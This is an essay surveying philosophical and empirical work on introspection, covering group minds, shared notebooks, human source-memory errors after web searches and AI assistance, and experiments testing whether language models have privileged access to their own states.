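In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) require that the mind introspected be one's own, but they don't require a special method. They want to study introspection in animals, machines and possible aliens as well as people, so they define it broadly. A system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control what it is doing. "Current" states include inactive stored beliefs. The system may use inference, and may use the same methods to understand others. So if Carruthers is right that people interpret themselves the same way they interpret others, they still introspect in this sense.

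One of the creatures Kammerer and Frankish imagine cannot detect its emotions directly. An unconscious process monitors its raised voice, its rapid gestures and the frightened faces around it, and makes it literally see red when it is angry. A bystander could notice the same signs, but Kammerer and Frankish treat this process as a possible form of introspection.

Kammerer and Frankish's definition excludes reading a colleague's notes, since the colleague's beliefs are not the reader's. But if Otto's notebook entry is one of his beliefs, he seems to be introspecting when he reads it. He can use the information immediately to decide where to walk. He need not think of the entry as a belief, because the definition requires only that the represented state be a mental state, not that the system represent it as one.

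Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, replies that this definition covers too many unrelated things to be worth studying. He compares it to "bistrospection", his invented term for any process by which a system represents local restaurants and can use the information to control its behaviour. Bistrospection would include a person looking up restaurants on his phone and aliens who land in front of a restaurant and mistake it for a rival group's fuel store. We would learn nothing about one by studying the other. Stoljar makes the same complaint about mind-reading, which the liberal definition counts as introspection when a person applies it to herself, even though she uses the same process to think about anyone else. He argues that one could equally call it "quatrospection" when she applies it to the singer Suzi Quatro.

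Stoljar also proposes that introspection should concern only conscious states and should use a distinctive process, different from the perception and inference we use to learn about other people's conscious states. On this definition Otto does not introspect the entry, because he has to look at it and because a stored belief is not conscious. Kammerer and Frankish can reply that they never meant to analyse the ordinary concept, and that requirements drawn from human self-reflection may prevent us from recognising introspection in other creatures.

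Stoljar's objection is a good one if the aim is to find out how a particular mental process works, because ownership alone doesn't show that. But a restriction on method can also be too strict. Schwitzgebel's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes any process that gives knowledge of one's own mind and other minds in a similar way. Suppose that Ann has an inner scanner of the kind Armstrong described, and that the cable lets her use it on Ben. Because the scanner now works on both of them, Schwitzgebel's restriction implies that she is no longer introspecting when she uses it on her own toothache, even though nothing about that use has changed. Stoljar can avoid this result because he contrasts introspection with ordinary outer perception and inference from behaviour, and the scanner involves neither.

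Kammerer and Frankish also discuss an argument, inspired by Kant, that anything capable of introspection must have a concept of itself, because a system has genuine mental states only if it can judge "These are my thoughts". They answer that this could at most settle how we use the word "mental". If a creature without a concept of itself had states that worked like thoughts, we could give those states another name and study how the creature keeps track of them. A creature that says "I believe that *p*" would presumably need some concept of itself anyway.

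### Minds without clear boundaries

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, accept the first reading. Replying to Kammerer and Frankish, they say that a process that aims to represent someone else's mind cannot be introspection. They find this difficult to apply because there may be no fact about whether a mind is someone else's.

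Schwitzgebel and Nelson's main example comes from Ann Leckie's science fiction novel *Ancillary Justice*. A computer called Aleph orbits a planet and communicates with 200 humanoid robots on the surface. If Aleph does all the thinking and the robots only relay what their cameras and microphones pick up, there is one mind. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only passes on their signals, there are 200. If Aleph and the robots all think for themselves and exchange only simple messages, there are 201. Schwitzgebel and Nelson are interested in a system between these extremes, with connections fast and rich enough to make it unclear whether there is one mind or 201.

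Platoon A looks at a field of flowers. Sixteen robots represent it as 50 per cent blue and four as 70 per cent. Aleph could adopt the majority view, or take a weighted average:

50% × 16/20 + 70% × 4/20 = 54%

Aleph could also stay undecided and give each figure some probability. It then sends its estimate back, and the robots may revise theirs. Later Aleph checks whether one robot, A3, has changed its estimate as expected. If the system is a single mind, Aleph is finding out about its own perception, but if A3 has a separate mind, Aleph is asking somebody else. If it is indeterminate how many minds there are, it is also indeterminate whether Aleph is introspecting. The first-person condition could still be true, since a requirement can be correct even if it is vague which cases meet it.

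Schwitzgebel and Nelson defend the possibility of such cases by imagining that we connect two minds gradually until they become one. It would be surprising if exchanging one extra bit of information turned two minds into one. An opponent might compare the change to water, which freezes suddenly as it cools. Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer that we have no reason to expect a sudden change in every such system, or at exactly the point where two minds become one. Another opponent might say that there is always a whole number of streams of consciousness, even if a change in that number makes almost no difference to how the system works. Then a tiny adjustment could turn 201 streams into one without any robot noticing or reporting it. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think this separates consciousness too sharply from psychology. Their argument assumes that consciousness depends on how a system processes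 information, so anyone who rejects this assumption can resist the argument.

Their second case concerns memory. The robots might keep records in a cabin that at least one of them can reach quickly, or write them on their bodies for other members of the platoon to read. Aleph might treat these records just like memories from a robot's internal store and be unable to tell them apart reliably. Schwitzgebel and Nelson compare this to Clark and Chalmers' argument. A robot that reads what is written on another's back is helping the platoon consult its own memory if the platoon is a single mind, but is reading a colleague's notes if each robot has its own mind. The reading looks the same either way, so we can't classify it without knowing how the rest of the system is organized.

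Aleph could also report a memory correctly without knowing where it was kept. Kammerer and Frankish suggest that we similarly can't introspect when or how we acquired our standing beliefs. They can imagine a creature that could, since a computer can easily record when its files were changed.

In the third case, Aleph and each robot have minds, and the system as a whole definitely has one too. When the robots answer Aleph's questions about the flowers, they are communicating with it. But through their replies the whole system may come to represent that three-quarters of its cognition in Platoon A puts the field at 70 per cent blue and the rest at 60 per cent. In doing so it introspects, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that it might feel the disagreement as ambivalence. The case isn't vague, but the same exchange is communication for the robots and introspection for the system, so we have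 to say whose introspection we are asking about.

In the fourth case, two robots, A1 and A2, do most of their thinking in a box that hovers between them. Three experiences arise in the box, and each robot also has one of its own. If there are exactly two minds, they might literally share the three experiences. When A1 introspects one of these, it learns about a state that belongs to both robots. Its introspection meets the first-person condition if the state need only be one's own, but perhaps not if the state must also be nobody else's. Alternatively, each robot might have its own copy of the three experiences. A1's introspection would then meet the condition on either reading, but the box would produce every experience twice merely because two robots were connected to it.

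Schwitzgebel and Nelson then add a switch that turns off the two private experiences. If this makes the robots one mind, a small change in experience has changed the number of minds. In a more extreme version, they imagine 200 robots that each have 999,999 experiences from the box and only one of their own, perhaps a faint shape at the edge of vision. Flipping the switch could then turn 200 minds into one and back again with almost no difference in what it was like to be them. If the robots instead remain separate, there are 200 minds whose experiences are exactly alike and come from the same processors. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think it may be better to give up the idea that minds always come in whole numbers.

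Schwitzgebel and Nelson also suggest that there may be such cases on Earth. Schwitzgebel has argued elsewhere that it is not unreasonable to think that the United States is conscious, in addition to its citizens. If it were, an opinion poll might be like Aleph's questions to the robots, but few people will accept the premise. The human examples are more persuasive. The Hogan twins are joined at the head and, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe them, have overlapping brain regions. People with dissociative identity disorder seem to have several personalities. Schwitzgebel and Nelson say that in such cases there might be no definite answer to whether there is one mind or two, so some of the thinking is neither clearly introspection nor clearly communication. They mention these cases only briefly, as possibilities, and do not examine the medical evidence.

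They also list people with split brains, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres, usually to treat epilepsy. *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* calls the subjects associated with the two hemispheres R and L. Most people can tell their own body from others because they feel it from the inside and move it directly. R cannot tell itself from L in this way, since they feel and move the same body, and could do so only by theoretical reasoning. This concerns knowledge of the body, not of thoughts, but it shows that two subjects can have an inside view of the same thing. It also shows that "one's own" can be ambiguous. If R and L are two minds in one person, and R somehow became aware of L's thoughts, the person would be learning about herself, but R would be learning about another mind.

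### Two people, one notebook

Otto and his twin Ingo share a notebook and trust everything in it. Each reads that the museum is on 53rd Street and says, "I believe it's on 53rd Street." Each report is about the twin who makes it, since "I" refers to the speaker. If both have accepted what they read, both reports are true.

If beliefs cannot extend into notebooks, the brothers have separate beliefs that come from the same source, and neither has looked into the other's mind. Each may introspect his current thought about the museum, but he does not do this by reading the notebook.

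The case is harder if the entry itself is a belief of both brothers, as Gertler said it would be if the mind could extend into a notebook. If introspection is, by definition, only of one's own states, Otto meets this requirement because the belief is his, unless the state must be *only* his. The weaker requirement seems more reasonable, because a state does not stop being Otto's when Ingo starts to share the notebook. We also need not say that Otto has introspected Ingo's mind. If the brothers had a joint bank account, Otto could find out how much money he had by looking at the balance. The money would also be Ingo's, but Otto couldn't conclude anything about Ingo without knowing that the account was joint.

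On the second interpretation, introspection depends on the right kind of process. Armstrong's view would exclude reading because it uses the eyes and not an inner scanner, so neither brother would introspect anything by reading. Someone who agrees with Clark that Otto's lookup is like introspection could say that Otto has introspected a state that is in fact Ingo's, without taking it to be Ingo's. The second interpretation doesn't rule this out in advance.

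But the brothers probably don't share a whole belief. Suppose Ingo hears that the museum has moved and stops trusting the entry before he tells Otto. Otto still believes the museum is on 53rd Street, but Ingo no longer does. If believing an entry requires being disposed to endorse it, the brothers share only the written part of their beliefs, and Otto can't tell from the notebook whether Ingo still trusts the entry. So each brother reports his own belief without introspecting the other's mind. Whether each has introspected his own mind depends on whether introspection requires a special method.

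### Several runs of one model

Kammerer and Frankish expect artificial agents to monitor their own internal states and share information about those states with other agents. They also report a suggestion that systems vulnerable to attack may benefit from several independent monitors of the same processes. Neither they nor Schwitzgebel and Nelson work out what this means for copies of a language model, but the cases above give some guidance.

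Suppose the same model is running in two separate conversations. The copies have identical weights and would answer many questions alike, but nothing in one conversation affects the other. If the connection between its parts is what makes something a single mind, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume, then similarity does not make the two copies one mind. So a copy that reports a belief it took from a retrieved page is not reporting what the other believes. The weights are more like the twins' notebook, since both copies draw on the same stored information, though each may combine it with a different document.

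One run may also leave written notes for another. The second run has to read them like any other text, much as a robot reads a simple message from Aleph. This looks like communication, unless the second run relies on the notes as Otto relies on his notebook. An engineer could instead copy the first run's key-value cache into the second, as in an experiment described later. The second run would then receive internal results of the first run's processing without reading a description of them. If someone asks the second run where its answer came from, it might correctly describe what happened in the first run while saying "I".

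## How well people know where their beliefs came from

Source monitoring is psychologists' term for identifying where a memory or belief came from. A month after her search, Clara still believes the figure she found for the depth of the lake, and her friend now asks where she got it rather than why she found it convincing. This question should be easier, because she only has to remember whether she read the figure online, heard it from a boatman or worked it out from a map.

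### Inferring where a memory came from

In the standard account, from Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay's *Source Monitoring* (1993), memories carry no label of origin, so people have to infer a memory's origin from its characteristics. Memories of things people saw or heard tend to contain more perceptual detail, such as a colour or a tone of voice, and more context, such as the place and the time of day, while memories of things they thought up tend to contain more traces of the mental effort involved. People usually make the inference quickly and without noticing, though they sometimes reason it out ("I can't have read it in the paper, because I was abroad that week").

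People sometimes mistake someone else's idea for their own, an error called cryptomnesia or unintended plagiarism. Suppose Tom suggests over dinner that Clara grow a pear tree flat against the wall of her shed, and in spring she remembers the idea and wonders whose it was. If she recalls Tom's voice, she will correctly credit him. But if she has forgotten the dinner and recalls only an evening she spent measuring the wall and comparing varieties of pear, she will conclude that the idea was hers, because her memory resembles a memory of something she worked out herself. In both cases she judges where the idea came from by the details she remembers. This method misleads her in the second case because she did think hard about the pear tree, but only after Tom had suggested it.

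An encyclopedia article also called *Source Monitoring* gives examples of how much the consequences vary. Someone may tell a joke to the person she heard it from, or mistake a dream of being abused for a memory of a real event. The second mistake is a failure of reality monitoring, which means telling what one perceived from what one produced oneself. In the standard laboratory test, as described by HED, a project that standardises descriptions of experiments, people meet some items from one source and some from another, for instance in a man's voice and a woman's. Later they say whether they recognise each item and, if so, which source it came from. Researchers score the two answers separately because a person can be sure that she has met a word before and have no idea who said it. (They have since given a related test to language models, which a later section describes.)

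Learning well can even go along with confusion about sources. *Children's ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment* describes a study by Ratner and Foley in which a child and an adult made a collage together. The children who learned the most were also the most likely to claim that they had placed pieces the adult had placed. Perhaps they had thought through the adult's moves as well as their own. *Erroneous memories arising from repeated attempts to remember* (2004) found that source errors can also increase when people recall things repeatedly, or for a long time, without considering where the memories came from. If Clara keeps telling people how deep the lake is, she may become less able to say how she learned it.

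Clara answers her friend by interpreting evidence, much as Carruthers would expect, but some of that evidence is available only to her, such as how vividly she remembers the page. So she may well identify her source more accurately than her friend would by guessing from what people usually read. Her browser history would probably be a more reliable guide than either of them. She can introspect how the memory seems to her now, but she got the figure last month, so she can only infer where it came from.

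### Adding a word to someone's notes

Healthy people can check a record against their own memories, so they should be harder to deceive than Otto, whose nephew forged an entry in his notebook. *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they are. In the first of three experiments, 72 students at the University of Waterloo heard lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed them into a computer file. The researchers then switched off the screen while the students counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the file reappeared, the students wrote the words on paper, consulting the file if they wished. They also rated their confidence, from 0 to 100 per cent, that each word had been on the recording. The researchers left the file unchanged for the first three lists, but added a word to it during the counting for the fourth.

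All 72 students copied out the added word, but 19 of them gave 0 per cent as their confidence that they had heard it. Average confidence in the added word was 79 per cent when it was in the middle of the list and 46 per cent when it was at the top, compared with 89 per cent for the genuine words. The researchers then told the students that a word might have been added and asked them to pick it out. In the middle group 28 per cent succeeded, and in the top group 53 per cent did. Guessing would have succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. A third of the middle group didn't detect the added word on any measure, as they were completely confident that they had heard it, mentioned nothing odd about it when questioned and then picked out a genuine word instead.

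At the end of the second and third experiments, which had 40 and 120 students, the researchers unexpectedly took the file away and asked the students which words had been on the last recording. The table gives the percentage of each kind of word that the students said they had heard on it.

| Kind of word | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| On the last recording | 66 | 70 |
| Added to the file | 60 | 48 |
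| On the third recording | 40 | 35 |
| On the first recording | 16 | 18 |
| New | 2.5 | 4 |

The students had seen the added word in the file a few minutes earlier, so their mistake was about its source. They thought they had heard a word they had only read. Words from the third recording are a stricter comparison than new words, because the students had heard and typed those too. The students accepted the added word more often than those words, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in either experiment after Risko and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

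So a false record can affect what people remember even when they no longer have it in front of them. If someone had asked one of these students why she believed the word was on the recording, she might have sincerely replied that she remembered hearing it. She would have known what she believed without knowing that the belief came from the false record.

Clark and Chalmers count automatic endorsement among the features that make Otto's notebook like a memory. The students' written answers suggest that they endorsed their files almost automatically, but they were less confident in the added word than in the genuine ones. In the third experiment, students who accepted an added word in the middle of the list took about 1.6 seconds to do so, compared with 1.1 seconds for a genuine word in that position. Some of them were presumably comparing the file with what they remembered, which Otto can't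 do. As a person relies more completely on a notebook, it becomes more like memory by Clark and Chalmers' standard, but she becomes less able to tell whether she wrote what is in it.

In a follow-up, *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) found that telling people that the researchers had tampered with an earlier list could make them less likely to accept another added word. Warning people before they saw a list that they would not have the file later could have the same effect. People who expect to manage without a file probably try harder to memorise the words, so they remember more to check it against.

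The lists were meaningless, and nobody had a reason to care about them. The percentages are also rough, because each student in the original experiments saw only one altered list. But the students had typed every word themselves and consulted the file less than a minute later, which should have made the changes easier to notice. Risko and colleagues expect people to be easier to deceive when they consult a note months after writing it, as they often do.

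### Overrating one's knowledge after a search

People who look up information online may overestimate how much they know, or they may think they remembered something they actually looked up. Either mistake can happen without the other, although discussions of the internet and memory often treat them as the same. For example, Clara may know that she found the depth of a lake online and still be too confident about an upcoming geography quiz. Or she may forget that she looked up the depth but judge her knowledge of geography quite accurately.

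The best-known study in this area, reported by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner in 2011, did not directly test either mistake. In four experiments, they found that people who expected to have access to information later remembered less of it, but were better at remembering where to find it. Remembering which folder contains a fact is different from remembering where one learned it. According to Pereira and colleagues, several later experiments also found that people who expect to have their notes at a test recall less than people who don't. Sparrow and colleagues also reported that hard questions make people think of computers, based on a Stroop task, in which people name the colour of printed words and slow down if a word is already on their minds. This finding has less support. Colin Camerer and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 2018, and *No conclusive evidence that difficult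 general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020) reports another unsuccessful attempt.

In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil tested whether searching the internet leads people to overestimate their own knowledge. PsyPost's *Searching the internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge* describes how they asked people to rate how well they could explain everyday matters, such as how zippers work. Some people first searched the internet to confirm their explanations, and the researchers told others not to. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated topics unaided, and those who had searched rated themselves higher. Giving people the same text that the searchers had found did not produce the effect, according to the BPS Research Digest. Something about searching, beyond reading the answers, therefore seems to raise people's ratings.

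Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, conducted eight experiments with a total of 1,917 people. In the simplest, people answered ten general-knowledge questions alone or with Google. Reynolds (2021), in *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge*, reports that the Google users were afterwards more inclined to agree with statements such as "I have a better memory than most people". In other experiments, they also expected to do better on a second test without Google, but did not. In an early pilot with 66 people, the average rating was 3.90 out of 5 for those who had used Google and 3.35 for those who had not.

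The effect depended on how people searched. *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) reports that participants who had to write down their own answers before consulting Google were less confident in their abilities than those who used Google normally. When the researcher delayed the search results by 25 seconds, Google users were no more confident than people who had answered alone. Ward concludes that a fast search keeps people from noticing how much of an answer comes from the internet, because they get it before they have found out whether they could have remembered it.

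But answering without Google may also have lowered people's ratings of themselves. *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* found in two experiments that taking a hard general-knowledge test lowered people's estimates of their own knowledge, intelligence and memory. Google users avoid this disappointment unless they have to write down a guess first or wait long enough to realise they don't have one. In another of Ward's experiments, some participants answered without Google and were then told they had got eight out of ten right. Those who believed this were as confident in their memories as the Google users. So using Google may raise people's opinion of themselves much as a good mark does. They are still wrong to take credit for the answers, but they can do so while remembering exactly where the answers came from.

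People also overrate their knowledge when they have not looked anything up. *Too humble for words* describes a finding by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb that people rate their ability to explain a natural phenomenon higher when they hear that experts understand it. This can't be because they forgot who gave them the explanation, since nobody gave them one. Other researchers have found some support for the effect of searching itself. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* lists six studies that found an illusion of knowledge after people consulted the internet or other sources, and one that did not.

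### Misremembering that one searched

Only the last of Ward's eight experiments tested whether people forget that they looked something up. Participants answered 50 questions, some from their own knowledge and others using either Google or Wikipedia. After a short break they saw the same questions mixed with 20 new ones, and said whether they had answered each one from memory, looked it up online or not seen it before. Google users were less accurate about their sources than Wikipedia users, and more often claimed that an answer they had found online came from memory.

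The source-monitoring framework can explain this. *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, an account from the University of Texas's McCombs business school, notes that both sites supplied the same answers, but Wikipedia surrounded them with other information that might help people recall reading them online. An answer shown alone at the top of a results page leaves little perceptual detail or context to remember.

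Mistakes of this kind seem to be fairly uncommon, at least soon after a search. In an earlier version of the experiment, 68 people each looked up 30 answers using either Google or Lycos, a search engine that few of them would normally have used. The Google group claimed more of these answers as their own, by about half a standard deviation (*p* = .043), but still wrongly claimed fewer than four of the 30 on average. However, participants took the memory test only a few minutes after searching, whereas Clara has had a month to forget.

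### Ideas developed with an AI assistant

People who work with an AI assistant may find it harder to keep sources apart, because they often contribute to the result themselves. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote texts elaborating on them, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say which ideas and texts they had produced with AI. They were most accurate about what they had produced entirely alone and least accurate when the chatbot had helped with only the idea or only the text.

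Participants remembered the sources of texts better than the sources of ideas. The study attributes this to its test, which showed them the texts word for word and so gave them more detail to recognise. When they could not remember where a text came from, they tended to guess that AI had helped, perhaps because the text read fluently, and a stranger reading it could have made the same guess. Participants were most confident about work they had done without AI, so their confidence partly reflected their accuracy, but they were overconfident overall.

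Mixed cases are probably the most like ordinary use. If Clara suspects that the lake is unusually deep, asks an assistant, and then refines its answer using something her father once told her, no single source produced her belief. To explain it correctly, she has to remember what she, the assistant, and her father each contributed, because "I looked it up" and "I knew it already" would each be only partly right.

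People who use an AI assistant can overestimate how well they are doing. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with the help of AI. On average, they scored about three points more than people normally do without it, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. A second study with 452 people had similar results. The participants knew they were using AI, so their overconfidence was not a failure of source memory.

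### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

It can be reasonable to believe something after forgetting where one learned it. Most people who believe that Everest is the highest mountain could not say who told them. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in the 1980s that people rarely keep track of their original reasons and should not try to, because it would clutter their minds. If people were justified in holding a belief only while they remembered the evidence for it, they would have to abandon most of what they believe. Harman held that people may keep a belief unless they come to think that their reasons for it were bad.

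Alvin Goldman used forgotten evidence to argue against internalism, the view that what a person is justified in believing depends only on what she can access by reflection. In his example, Sally read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of the *New York Times*. She still believes that broccoli is healthy, but she has forgotten where she read it and has no other evidence. Goldman thinks she is justified because she acquired the belief from a good source. In a second version, Sally read the same claim in the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid she had no good reason to trust, and has also forgotten the source. Goldman thinks she is not justified in this version, even though she may remember exactly the same things as in the first.

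An internalist can answer that Sally still has some evidence. She seems to remember that broccoli is healthy, and she knows that most of what she remembers in this way is true. On this view, both Sallys are justified, and the one who read the tabloid was merely unlucky, or careless in the past. Smithies, as an internalist, would presumably have to treat the two alike. Internalists and their opponents disagree about whether forgotten carelessness can still count against what a person believes today. People who think it can must accept that she may be unable to discover by reflection whether her belief is justified.

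On either view, Sally cannot report her original reason. Asked why she believes broccoli is healthy, she can say she seems to remember reading it somewhere, which describes her present state of mind and may be the most accurate answer available. She can also cite support she has found since, such as her doctor's advice. That may be a good reason to keep believing it, but it is not why she first did. People readily present later reasons as their original ones, as the participants did when they explained choices they had not made. Or she can guess that she read it in the *Times* because she reads the *Times* most days. She will often be right, but her husband could make the same guess from knowing her habits.

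Forgetting the source of a belief also makes it harder to correct a mistake. Harman thinks Sally should give up her belief once she learns that her reasons were bad. But if she has forgotten that she read it in the *Enquirer*, she may see the paper retract the article without realising that this affects her belief, and so keep it. A notebook can make correction easier than ordinary memory does. If Otto writes down where he found each fact, he can later cross out everything from a source he no longer trusts, whereas Inga cannot pick out those facts if she has forgotten where she learned them.

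## Whether language models have access to themselves that an observer lacks

Sally's husband can guess where she read about broccoli because he knows her habits. An outsider might likewise be able to supply everything in a language model's account of itself. Models learn from people's descriptions of their own thinking and from text about how language models work, so they can produce a plausible self-description without drawing on anything going on inside them. Researchers disagree about what else a report needs to count as introspection.

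### Two standards for a model's report

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a lightweight standard: a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model, and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. This excludes mere imitation. When Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 was used to write a short poem about elephants and then describe the creative process, the description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the description most likely mimicked what human writers say.

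Comșa and Shanahan's positive example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each next word. Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature, and the model has no direct access to it. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains and answered "high". By the lightweight standard, the model introspected, because the temperature affected the sentence and the model reached its report by reasoning about the sentence. Comșa and Shanahan offer this as an illustration. They did not measure how often the model judges its temperature correctly, and they mention that it is sometimes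 wrong.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. If she says that she has a fever, she is right about her own state, and that state caused her report, but she has not introspected. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process that is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The model may still make mistakes. Without the limit on computation, hardly anything would qualify, because an engineer with the weights and enough computing power could in principle work out everything that happens in the model.

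Song and colleagues also tested how well models judge their own sampling temperature. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence, at temperatures from 0 to 2. All four nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. In a second test, models judged the temperature used for their own sentences no better than other models that read the request and the sentence, and neither did better than chance.

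This disagreement resembles the one about Otto. Gemini consults its sentence as Otto consults his notebook. Comșa and Shanahan accept this and, citing Clark and Chalmers, remark that the line between internal and external is blurred even in people. Song and colleagues require the model to have an advantage over an observer, which Schwengerer and Gertler could not find in Otto's case. The standard used by Song and colleagues is more useful for deciding whether to trust a model's account of itself.

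### Comparing a model with an observer

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure this advantage. Suppose model A would continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". Instead of letting A write the continuation, the researchers ask it what the second letter would be. The correct answer is "u". Model B, trained on thousands of examples of how A responded to other prompts, has to predict the same letter. If both models relied only on patterns in those examples, A should do no better than B. If A is more accurate, the difference suggests how much A can tell about itself that B could not learn from A's past behaviour.

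In one comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time, a difference of 16.7 percentage points. GPT-4o is the more capable model, so greater capability does not explain Llama's advantage. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama predicted it.

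| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

The models needed training to predict their own behaviour this well. Before training, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly only 32.6 per cent of the time, little better than if it had always given the most common answer. The observer would probably not have caught up with more training examples, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training in self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time.

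Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may succeed by self-simulation. Model A would first work out internally that it would say "Fuji", then pick out the second letter. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write. A model presumably cannot compose a whole review internally before producing its first word. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, call self-simulation a very limited kind of introspection, because it tells a model what it would say but not why.

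Self-simulation is similar to the transparency method, so if the transparency method is introspection, perhaps self-simulation is too. But it is hard to see how self-simulation could meet the standard of Song and colleagues, although they cite this experiment as evidence of privileged access. An outsider could give A the phrase about the mountain and read the second letter of its answer, using about the same amount of computation. Binder and colleagues say that in practice one could simply do this.

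### When the observer is almost the same model

A model may also predict itself well merely because it resembles itself. An identical twin who shares his brother's tastes can predict what his brother will order by considering what he would order himself, without any access to his brother's mind. GPT-4o differs from Llama in many ways, so its failure to predict Llama does not show that a model very similar to Llama would fail.

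Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with close relatives, including copies of one model that differed only in the random numbers from which training began. They used 21 open models, whose weights anyone can download, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. The internal state in question was the probability that a model assigns to a sentence. For a pair such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", its preference is

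*D* = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer (*M*). If a model introspects, its *M* should correlate more closely with its own *D* than with the *D* of a very similar model.

Song, Mahowald and Hu found no such advantage. The models were good at picking the grammatical sentence by either measure, but *M* and *D* correlated only weakly, never above .25 even within a single model. After allowing for how similar two models were, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted another model's. The results were the same when the task was to choose which of two words better continued a text, including texts made of nonsense or random words.

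This is good evidence against one kind of access, but the questions were about English, not about the model. A person may say that "Whom did you see?" is correct even though she would never say it, and this is not a failure of introspection. The comparison with a twin would also miss any success by self-simulation, because a twin that worked out its own answer would usually reach A's answer too. Larger closed models might do better, as Song, Mahowald and Hu acknowledge.

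Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested a wider range of models without training them for the purpose, among them GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- predicting a particular word, up to the tenth, of an answer the model has not yet written
- predicting what it would choose in an ethical dilemma if it could reason first
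- working out which of five similar questions led to an answer it gave
- writing clues to a secret word, from which a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = .021). But Naphade and colleagues did not compare models with nearly identical ones, so similarity could account for the difference. Similarity is an especially natural explanation in the clue task, because two copies of a model will associate the same clues with the same words. Nearly all the models scored over 90 per cent on that task anyway.

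Naphade and colleagues' most interesting result is from the ethical dilemmas. When GPT-5.2 predicted what it would choose after reasoning, its predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than the answers it gave when asked to choose immediately. This could reflect knowledge of its own future decision, or the request to predict could have led it to consider the dilemma more carefully. The researchers suggest something like the second explanation. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that such requests spread attention over more of the text, and they conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

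### Reporting what one's decisions depend on

Plunkett and colleagues asked models about the reasons for their choices, which users usually care about more than the second letter of an answer. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. "Macbeth", for instance, was always choosing between two apartments that differed in five features, such as size and ceiling height. He preferred the one with the higher score:

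score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅

Here each *x* is the value of a feature and each *w* is the weight that Macbeth gives it, a random number between −100 and 100. The researchers showed the models 50 of each character's choices but never the weights. They then used the models' new choices to estimate the weights the models were using, and in separate sessions asked the models to report those weights.

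| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, which had not seen the choices | .10 | −.01 |
| After training on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| After further training on reporting other characters' weights | .74 | .75 |

The original models are the equivalent of Nisbett and Wilson's observers. The trained models did much better than them, and could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random. The trained models also could not look back at their choices, because they never chose and reported in the same session. The second round of training also improved their reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled. But an observer who had seen the choices could estimate the weights from them, as the researchers did, so the models' advantage is over people who have not seen how they behave.

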